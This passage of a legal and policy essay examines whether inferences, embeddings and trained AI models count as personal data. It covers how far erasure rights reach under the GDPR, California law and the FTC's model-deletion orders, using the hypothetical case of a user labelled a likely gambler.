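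Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal can accommodate that last case, because it requires companies to justify inferences rather than banning them. An app could easily justify using the score to hide promotions, but it would struggle to justify selling the score to a lender. Their best argument against bans is that a ban covers only the uses lawmakers have thought of. People also can't complain about an inference they don't know exists, and Ruth never learned why the lender refused her. If companies had to justify inferences in advance, she wouldn't need to discover the harm first.

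Their proposal is harder to apply to a recommender that stores only embeddings, because there may be no inference for the company to state or for Ruth to challenge. An auditor could instead check whether people with Ruth's habits get far more betting content than others. But someone would still have to decide how accurate a prediction needs to be for each purpose, since 72 per cent may be enough for hiding an advert but far too low for refusing a loan.

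## European law on erasing inferences and trained models

If Ruth lives in the European Union, she can challenge the "likely gambler" label whether it came from her own data or from other people's. The GDPR covers personal data, which it defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and a guess about Ruth fits that definition. Her rights may not cover a small change that her viewing made to a shared model, because nobody can connect the change to her.

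### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR requires a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to erase someone's data without undue delay if any of six grounds applies. Ruth could use three of them. She can object to the processing, show that it was unlawful, or withdraw her consent if the app relied on it and has no other legal basis. The other grounds cover data that the controller no longer needs, data that another law requires it to delete, and data that an online service collected from a child on the basis of consent.

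A controller can refuse to erase data it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or official task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics, or for legal claims. The lender that rejected Ruth's application could probably keep it for a while in case she sues. Under one of the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, statistical results should not support decisions about particular people. A recommender is built to make such decisions, so the app would have a weak case for calling it a statistical use.

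The app has a month to respond, or three for a complex request, which would often leave time for the weekly or monthly retraining that practitioners described to Lubitzsch and colleagues. If the app has passed the label on, it must tell each recipient about the erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar problem in *Proximus* (2022). The publisher of a telephone directory removed a subscriber's details on request, but they reappeared after a routine update from the phone company. The Court held that the publisher had to pass on the withdrawal of consent to the phone company and to other publishers that had received the details.

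### When an inference is personal data

The Court of Justice of the EU at first took a narrow view of when assessments of a person are personal data. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the legal analysis in their files. The Court held that the facts about them in the analysis were personal data, but that the analysis itself was not. It took a broader view in *Nowak* (2017), where an Irish trainee accountant asked for his exam script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because opinions and assessments count if their content, purpose or effect links them to a person.

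The content of the label "likely gambler" links it to Ruth. Her embedding has no readable content, but its purpose links it to her, because the app uses it to decide what to show her. Ruth can be identifiable even if the app doesn't have her name. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, describes an advertising company that knows people only by codes derived from their devices. The EDPB considers these people identifiable because the company can tell them apart and show them different adverts.

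A guess can also count as sensitive data. The GDPR bans the use of "special categories" of data, such as data about health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even though customers might have been buying for someone else. On that reasoning, an app that labelled Ruth a likely gambling addict would probably be processing health data, since gambling disorder is a recognised illness. It is less clear whether the label "likely gambler" would count as health data.

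Whether information is personal data can depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU banking agency collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, replaced their names with codes, and sent the comments to a consultancy. The Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them but were not necessarily personal data for the consultancy, which might have had no realistic way to identify anyone. Similarly, if the app sent Ruth's embedding to an independent research institute that had no way to connect the embedding to her, she might be able to demand its erasure from the app but not from the institute.

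### Objecting to an inference or correcting it

Erasing the label doesn't stop the app from inferring it again the next day. The right to object in Article 21 is more useful for that, because it stops the processing itself. Ruth can use it if the company behind the app relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis for using data without consent unless the person's interests or rights outweigh the company's interests. She must give reasons that relate to her situation, such as trying to stop gambling, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers. She needs no reason to object to direct marketing, including the profiling behind it, and the company can't refuse. She could therefore end profiling for bookmakers' adverts, but might have to argue her case over the betting videos in her feed.

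Two judgments from December 2023 about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, show how these rights apply to financial profiles. SCHUFA had kept records of people's release from their debts for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted them after six months. The Court held that SCHUFA could not keep the records longer than the register did, and that people could demand their erasure. In the other case, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The GDPR restricts such decisions and in many cases entitles people to human review. If the label largely determined the lender's refusal, Ruth might have a claim against the company whose app produced the label as well as against the lender.

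The right to rectification, in Article 16, lets people correct inaccurate data, but it works much less well for a probability than for a wrong date of birth. Guidelines on profiling that the EDPB endorsed in 2018 give an example in which a surgery's computer places a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease. The classification can be statistically correct even if he never becomes ill, though he can add a statement with better information. Similarly, "72 per cent of people with these habits gamble" could be true even if Ruth has never placed a bet, which makes it harder to correct than the label "gambler".

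The same guidelines apply the rights to erasure and rectification to both the data that goes into a profile and the profile itself. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that a company should have to show in advance that an inference is reasonable, but the guidelines don't require this.

### The dispute over trained models

Labels and user embeddings are fairly easy cases because the app stores them separately for each person. Regulators and scholars disagree about the shared parameters.

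Veale, Binns and Edwards argued in 2018 that some models could be personal data. They pointed to membership inference and model inversion, an attack that reconstructs information about people in the training data from a model's outputs. A model open to such attacks resembles pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The GDPR still treats pseudonymised data as personal if someone can use additional information to identify the people in it. On this view, people's rights of access, erasure and objection could apply to the model itself.

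The data protection authority of Hamburg took the opposite position in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model stores no personal data because training breaks text into fragments of words and keeps only mathematical relationships among them. Under this view, erasure requests could apply to what a user types into a system and what the system produces, but not to the model. The authority also concluded that a developer's breach of data protection law while training a model does not by itself make a company's use of that model unlawful.

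The argument from fragments is weak. A compressed file contains no readable names either, but anyone with the right program can recover them. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, a model from which data about a fictional author had supposedly been removed still reproduced a long sentence about him word for word. A Munich court rejected a related argument in a copyright case in November 2025, holding that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics that simple prompts could reproduce. The Hamburg authority's argument that extracting data about a particular person can take disproportionate effort is stronger, but the effort required varies from model to model.

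In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous must be decided case by case. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract a person's training data directly from it or obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. This assessment must consider all the means that the company or anyone else might reasonably use. Regulators should look at how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood known attacks.

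None of the three discusses Ruth's app, but their reasoning suggests the answers in the table.

| What remains | Veale, Binns and Edwards | Hamburg authority | EDPB opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's embedding, stored under her account number | Personal data | Personal data, since the argument covers only language models | Personal data |
| Vector of the clip that only Ruth watched | Personal data if an attack could reveal her viewing | Not covered by the argument | Personal data unless such an attack is very unlikely |
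| Vector of a video with a million viewers | Probably not her personal data | Not covered by the argument | Probably not her personal data |
| A language model that can recite one of her messages | Personal data | Only the recited message is personal data | Personal data |

The EDPB's test protects every person in the training data, so a model would not be anonymous if a realistic attack could identify just a few of them with certainty, even if its average result was good.

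### A legal test based on the never-exposed model

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, data counts as anonymous if it meets three criteria: it contains no combination of attributes unique to one person, it cannot be linked to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about someone from it. The EDPB applies the third criterion to AI models, which it describes as data that represents correlations among the original records. If data fails a criterion, further analysis may still show that it is anonymous.

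An inference is specific if it relates to one identifiable person. To be meaningful as well, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests and must depend on the data under test rather than on general knowledge or facts about the population. In the EDPB's example, someone might infer from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that a man called Connor likes green. That inference is personal data about Connor, but the statement isn't.

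The best way to check whether a result relates to a person is to trace how an inference about them arises. If the system is too opaque for that, the EDPB proposes a comparison that uses almost the same notation as research on unlearning. A(D) is the result of processing all the data, and A(D′) is the result without that person's records. If an inference about the person works equally well with both, it comes from the population rather than the person's own data. If it works only with A(D), the result relates to that person.

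The estimated chance that a user with Ruth's three habits gambles is 71.839 per cent with her records and 71.835 per cent without them, a difference too small for anyone to act on. The app's general pattern is therefore not Ruth's personal data, although the label becomes her personal data once the app attaches it to her. But the vector for the tipster's clip is (0.1, 0.05) with her records and (0, 0) without them, so anyone who can connect the first vector to Ruth learns something they could not learn from the second.

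This standard is less demanding than exact unlearning. Ruth's viewing raised Nadia's score for a betting video, which is residual influence. But the model can keep the higher score and still be anonymous if nobody can learn anything about Ruth from that score.

The EDPB describes comparing two versions of the result, but training involves chance, so a company would need several runs of each. A company that has already deleted the original data can instead show that the inference could have come from general knowledge.

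A model's status can also change, because data that is anonymous today becomes personal again if identification becomes realistic. The EDPB expects AI agents to make it cheaper to identify people. It took comments on its draft guidelines until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

### Which remedies regulators accept

Article 17 doesn't mention retraining or unlearning. Shrishak's report for the EDPB treats retraining without the deleted data as the effective method. Opinion 28/2024 lists unlearning techniques and output filters among the measures that can reduce the risk to people, but it doesn't equate either with erasure. According to the opinion, regulators can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to delete part of the dataset or, where proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. United States regulators have used such orders more often than European regulators.

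In guidance published in 2025, France's regulator, the CNIL, advised that a developer that can identify a person's data in a model should retrain the model, unless that would be disproportionate. In that case, the developer may filter the model's outputs instead, if it can show that the filter is effective and robust. The CNIL prefers filters with general rules against producing personal data to filters that use a list of people who have objected, because the list is itself a record of them.

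Under the Hamburg authority's view, Ruth could be entitled only to a filter on a language model. Under the EDPB's test, a filter helps against queries but not against direct extraction from the parameters. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can run them without the filter. Filters are also a form of suppression, and suppressed information often leaks when a model is questioned in different ways.

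They can also block too much. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could not block it without also blocking other information about the person.

### What regulators found when they checked

The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), adopted in February 2026, reports how organisations handle erasure. The 32 participating authorities contacted 7,943 organisations, of which 764 answered. More than half of the respondents were public bodies, and most had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average".

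Many organisations anonymise data instead of deleting it, often because they want to keep it for statistics. Several authorities found that organisations were unsure what anonymisation requires. Some had only replaced names with codes or masked part of the data, which does not satisfy the GDPR. An app that replaced Ruth's name with a number but kept her watch history would not satisfy it either.

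Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for erasing data from them and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup can be unwise, since its purpose is to survive an attack intact. But an organisation that leaves a backup unaltered should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the backup, because otherwise Ruth's history could return after a server failure.

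The main text of the review does not mention AI models. Its questions covered procedures, staff training and retention periods, so its "average" rating does not measure whether companies remove people's influence from parameters. The fines it cites are small. A Finnish parking company paid €70,000 after failing to delete data, among other breaches, and a Dutch company paid €6,000 for ignoring requests. The legal maximum is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but fines as small as those cited would give a company little financial reason to retrain a large model.

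### The proposed rule on sensitive data in models

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change concerns special categories of data, such as health or religion, that end up in AI models. A developer that collects text from the web will almost inevitably pick up some of this data, and the GDPR's current ban on processing it has no exception written for this case.

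The proposal would add one. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data, and remove any they found in a training set or a model. If removal required disproportionate effort, they would instead have to prevent the data from influencing outputs or reaching third parties. A recital gives having to re-engineer the model as an example of disproportionate effort.

Suppose a developer trains an AI assistant on a chat in which Ruth describes her treatment for gambling addiction. If the developer later finds this information in the model, under the proposal it could leave the parameters unchanged and install a filter. It could then lawfully suppress some of the most sensitive kinds of data instead of removing them. The proposal does not amend Article 17, so courts might have to decide whether Ruth could still insist on erasure.

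Much would depend on how courts interpreted "disproportionate effort". Removing a record can be quick if the model was trained in shards, but can take months of retraining if it is one huge model. If courts looked only at the effort required at the time of the request, a developer that had not planned for deletion would have a better excuse for refusing than one that had.

The EU member states' governments agreed their position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. The Council presidency had suggested limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" processing of sensitive data. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the agreed text follows this approach, so developers could not collect such data deliberately. They would have to delete any they found or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. Read literally, "technically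 impossible" would be a much narrower excuse than "disproportionate effort", because a developer can nearly always retrain the model without the data.

A separate clause, Article 88bis, would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. The Council rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had also opposed that plan.

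None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, after which the institutions can begin negotiating the final text. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart.

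Supporters want lower costs and clearer rules. Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Another argument for the exception is practical: retraining an entire model to remove one stray sentence could cost a great deal and protect the person little more than a good filter would. Some supporters of reform think the Council has weakened it. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained in June that the Council was moving substance from the articles into the recitals and leaving more to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

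Critics object most to Article 88bis. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' interests would automatically outweigh people's rights, even for decades-old data and for people who were never their customers. That may overstate the change. Cornelißen points out that the clause refers to the existing rule on legitimate interests, which requires a company to weigh its interests against the person's. Still, a law that names AI as a legitimate interest would probably make it harder for Ruth's interests to prevail. It would also make it harder for her to demand erasure because the training was unlawful.

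noyb and Cornelißen also differ on the safeguards. noyb dismisses the clause's reference to the right to object as a repetition of existing law. Cornelißen reads it as allowing people to object to any AI processing, whatever its legal basis, which would be an improvement on Article 21.

EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the early decision by the Council of the EU to drop changes to the definition of personal data and to the rules on automated decisions, but found that other problems remained. Latvia told the Council that an exception for AI alone would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. An AI-only exception would not cover a hospital database that wrongly contained Ruth's treatment record.

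### The Irish regulator and AI agents

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. On 4 December 2026 it published *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, about assistants that connect to people's email and messages. Several companies had planned to train models on data that these tools extracted from private messages, but committed not to after talks with the DPC. The DPC considers such training a breach of the GDPR.

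It is partly concerned with people who never chose to use an agent. If Nadia connected an agent to her email, it could read messages in which Ruth described her gambling losses. Ruth probably wouldn't know that a company had this data, so she could hardly ask the company to erase it.

The commission also told the companies that they may not train on special categories of data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several have committed not to use such data, and talks continue. The commission did not name those companies or publish their commitments, so outsiders can't yet check whether the companies are honouring them.

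Keeping messages out of training avoids having to remove them from the model's parameters later. But the statement covers only training, not erasure. An agent that reads Ruth's email to Nadia could still save a note about Ruth's losses in Nadia's memory file, and neither Ruth's settings nor her deletion of the original email would affect that note.

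## United States law and orders to delete models

If Ruth lived in the United States, her rights would depend mainly on her state. The main federal privacy laws cover particular kinds of data, such as medical, financial and children's records, but not a history of betting videos. Since 2020, California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the country's first general consumer privacy law, has let people ask a business to delete their personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can go further in some cases and order a company to destroy a model.

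### California's definition of personal information

The CCPA's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws from a person's data to build a profile of her preferences, behaviour or predispositions. California's Attorney General concluded in *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022) that people's right to see their information covers inferences that a business generated internally.

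An inference counts as personal information under the CCPA only if the business drew it from the kinds of information the law lists, such as online activity or purchases, and uses it to profile the person. If a business works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel and then deletes it, the postcode doesn't meet the second condition. The "likely gambler" label meets both conditions. Ruth's embedding probably does too, because the app calculates it from her viewing and uses it to predict what she will watch.

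Ruth could therefore ask to see the label, which she may not have known existed. The business could keep its algorithm secret, but it would have to disclose the label unless it could show that the label was itself a trade secret.

### Deleting inferences that a business made itself

The right to delete is narrower for now. It covers information that a business "has collected from the consumer", according to the current wording in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, an online copy of the statute. The app collected Ruth's watch history from her, but it produced the label itself. The right to see information covers whatever a business has collected "about" a person, and Bonta and Lee relied partly on this difference in wording. On that reading, Ruth can demand to see the label but not to have it deleted.

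SB 923, which became law in September 2026, widens the right to cover information collected "from or about the consumer", according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Venable's *State Quick Hits California Privacy Law Update* (2026). Bonta and Lee treat an inference that a business creates as something it has "collected about" the person, so the new wording should cover the label.

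A company could still dispute this. The deletion clause doesn't mention inferences, and the legislature's stated concern was data that businesses get from third parties. The CCPA defines collecting as buying, gathering, obtaining, receiving or accessing information, which doesn't obviously include creating it. The Attorney General's opinion doesn't bind the courts. But Ruth seems to have the better argument, because the legislature said it intended the deletion right to cover all personal information about a person "regardless of source", and the CCPA counts profile inferences as personal information.

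The rules for data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, are clearer. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, brokers must delete personal information, including "inferences made from the personal information". People can use a state website to send a single request to all registered brokers. Brokers have had to act on these requests since August 2026, and must check every 45 days that they haven't acquired the same information again. Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that another new law shortens the interval to 30 days. If a broker had bought Ruth's label from the app, she could have the broker's copy deleted without relying on SB 923.

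Even after January, the app will have several grounds for refusing. A business can keep information that it reasonably needs to provide a service the person requested, to maintain security, or for internal uses that match the person's expectations. An app might argue that users expect it to remember their tastes, but that argument would be weak against someone who has just asked it to forget them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 923 (Becker)* (2026) calls the breadth of these exemptions a remaining loophole. If the app refuses, Ruth would have to rely on a regulator, because the CCPA lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

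Under the state's regulations, reproduced in Prighter's *Requests to Delete*, a business can also comply without erasing the person's information, by removing what identifies her or combining it with other people's. Archives and backups are exempt from erasure. The vector of a video with a million viewers might already count as combined information, so a deletion request probably wouldn't require the app to change it.

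### Personal information held in AI systems

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), known as AB 1008, amended the state's definition of personal information to specify that it can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". An earlier draft of the bill referred instead to the "model weights of artificial neural networks", which are a model's parameters.

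Industry groups objected to the draft, arguing that weights contain no personal data, so a company couldn't search them in response to a request. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) records this argument, which is close to the Hamburg authority's. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, compared language models to compressed files. She argued that a business could put personal information into a model and sell the model, and that the law should treat this like selling a compressed spreadsheet of the same information. She agreed to the new wording to make the clause clearer.

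The change shifted the focus from what a model stores to what a system can produce. Staff at the state's privacy agency supported the bill. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, wrote that the bill restated existing law and that people's rights to see, correct and delete their information already applied to AI systems.

AB 1008 is less clear about what a company must do to delete the information. Francis, Do and Gray point out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that the law doesn't define "systems", which could mean the model alone or the whole product around it. They cite a legislative analysis suggesting that a company could comply by filtering the system's inputs and outputs, leaving the person's data out of training, fine-tuning the model or editing its parameters. Filtering only suppresses the information,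 so on this view a company could satisfy a deletion request while its model still held it.

If the model itself contains personal information, a filter might not be enough, and a company that bought or licensed the model would also have the duties of one that buys a database of personal information. Francis and colleagues expect the Attorney General or the privacy agency to settle the question through guidance, rules or enforcement.

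AB 1008 applies more clearly to a language model that can recite Ruth's messages than to the small changes she made to a recommender, such as Nadia's higher score for a betting video. This is because the app can't output anything about Ruth from that score.

### The FTC's orders from 2019 to 2023

The FTC acts under a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that promises to delete photos and keeps them has deceived its users, and the FTC can order it to give up what it gained from the deception. If the order requires the company to destroy models built from the data, it is called a model deletion order, or algorithmic disgorgement.

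The first such order came in December 2019, against the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. The firm had obtained data on roughly 87 million Facebook users, mostly through a personality quiz that their friends had taken. It had filed for bankruptcy in 2018, so the order had little effect on its business.

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without properly asking them, and that it kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite having promised to delete them. This is close to Ruth's situation, because the company allegedly kept both the data and what it had learned from it.

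Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, false matches led staff to follow customers, search them or accuse them in front of others.

| Order | Data to destroy | Derived material to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Facebook data collected through the quiz app | Any information or work product, including algorithms and equations, that came "in whole or in part" from the data |
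| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts; face embeddings made without users' express consent | Models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Customers' photos and videos that its facial-recognition system had used or collected | Data, models and algorithms derived "in whole or in part" from those images |

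The words "in part" make these definitions very broad. A company would have to destroy a model even if only 3 million of the 300 million photos used to develop it came from people who never agreed to their use. Approximate unlearning wouldn't satisfy a literal reading of such an order, because the altered model would still have been developed partly with those photos. A company that had trained separate models on separate shards of its data might need to destroy only the models whose shards contained those photos.

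The definitions also differ. The one in the Cambridge Analytica order covers "information", so it would include a label such as "likely gambler". The one in the Everalbum order covers models developed using biometric information, and a company could argue that this excludes a student model trained only on another model's scores. The Rite Aid order covers more copies, because it required the company to tell third parties that had received the images to delete the images and anything they had developed from them.

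### The OkCupid settlement and Clarifai's deletion

In 2014 Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, asked the dating site OkCupid for data. Some OkCupid executives were investors in Clarifai. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), OkCupid handed over nearly 3 million photos, with location and demographic data, without telling the people pictured or restricting how Clarifai could use them. OkCupid's privacy policy ruled out such a transfer.

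The FTC opened an investigation after a newspaper report in 2019 and announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, on 30 March 2026. The settlement bars the companies for 20 years from misrepresenting how they handle data, but it didn't require anyone to delete data or models. The companies paid no penalty because the FTC can't impose one for this kind of violation. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

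A week later, on 7 April, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*. On 16 April, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted the models it had trained on the photos, and that nobody outside the company had received the data.

Twelve years had passed since the transfer. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. Neither news report mentions an outside check, so the evidence that the models are gone is the company's own statement. According to The Next Web, nobody knows whether the models survive elsewhere, for example through licences to other companies or in models built from them. Clarifai said it had not shared the data, but a company can license a model without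 sharing the photos used to train it.

An inspector would also have struggled to verify the deletion. They could have confirmed that certain files no longer existed, but to know that the list of files was complete, they would have needed a record of every model Clarifai had trained since 2014 and the data used to train each one.

On the day the FTC announced the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026) point out in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy didn't require deletion either. Under the previous chair, Lina Khan, deletion had been a common part of privacy settlements, including those with Amazon and Weight Watchers. Meador also said that all options remained "on the table"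 and that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". The FTC may therefore order fewer deletions, but it hasn't given up the power to order them.

Trahan said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place". An FTC spokesperson dismissed the complaint as baseless and invented by Democrats.

### Arguments for and against destroying models

The legal case for destroying models starts from the "algorithmic shadow" that deleted data leaves in models trained on it. If a company deletes unlawfully obtained photos but keeps the facial-recognition system it trained on them, it keeps most of what it gained. Supporters argue that a right to delete data can't address this, so regulators must sometimes order companies to destroy the model as well.

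The OkCupid case strengthens that argument. The FTC could not fine the companies, so a deletion order was one of the few ways it could have imposed a consequence on anyone for the transfer. Without such orders, a company that takes data unlawfully may face little more than having to promise not to repeat the conduct.

Supporters of deletion orders acknowledge that destroying a model has drawbacks. Customers may depend on the product, and most of the people whose data trained the model may have agreed to that use. A large company can pay to train a replacement, but a small one may go out of business.

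Critics call the remedy disproportionate because the penalty doesn't depend on how much the unlawful data contributed. Cambridge Analytica's models could hardly have existed without the Facebook data, so destroying them removed something the firm should never have had. But in the example with 300 million photos, the company could retrain on the 297 million lawful ones, and this never-exposed model might be almost the same as the deleted one. The penalty would then mainly be the cost of retraining, which might range from trivial for a small model to enormous for a large one.

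A rule that required regulators to prove how much the data mattered would be hard to enforce, because tests for influence often miss it and depend on data and code that the company controls. "In part" is a crude standard, but it is easier to enforce. A regulator could instead require the company to destroy the model unless it can prove by an exact method that the model's remaining parts never used the unlawful data. Companies would then have a reason to keep records and train in shards before anyone complained.

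Critics also argue that destruction is a poor remedy for many of the harms regulators use it to address. Rite Aid's customers were harmed because staff acted on false matches. Destroying the images and models did nothing for customers whom staff had already accused of theft, and a replacement system trained on lawful photos could have made the same mistakes. The order prevented this through a separate five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

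### What a deletion order reaches

Suppose the FTC found that the company behind Ruth's app had collected viewing data unlawfully, and ordered the company to destroy the data and everything it had derived from them. The table shows how far such an order would reach if it used the broadest wording above and the company complied.

| Where the influence survives | Would the order reach it? |
|---|---|
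| Shared parameters of the app's own model | Yes, including changes too small to measure |
| Ruth's label, embedding and any written summary about her | Yes, if the order covers derived information as well as models |
| An advertising model trained on the recommender's scores | Probably, if the app still owns it |
| Models and copies held by other companies | Only if the order makes the app notify them and they comply |
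| Nadia's clicks on videos that Ruth's viewing put in her feed | Doubtful, because Nadia supplied those clicks herself |
| The lender's refusal | No |
| The same inference from other people's lawful data | No |

An order to delete a model avoids the hardest part of machine unlearning. The company discards all the parameters, so nobody has to work out how Ruth's data changed them. But if the company trains the replacement on Nadia's clicks, which Ruth's data influenced, some of that influence will carry over to the new model.

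Such an order also protects people only after a regulator has investigated a company and found that it broke the law. If the app collected Ruth's history lawfully and she later changed her mind, the FTC would have no violation to punish, and she would have only her rights under state law.
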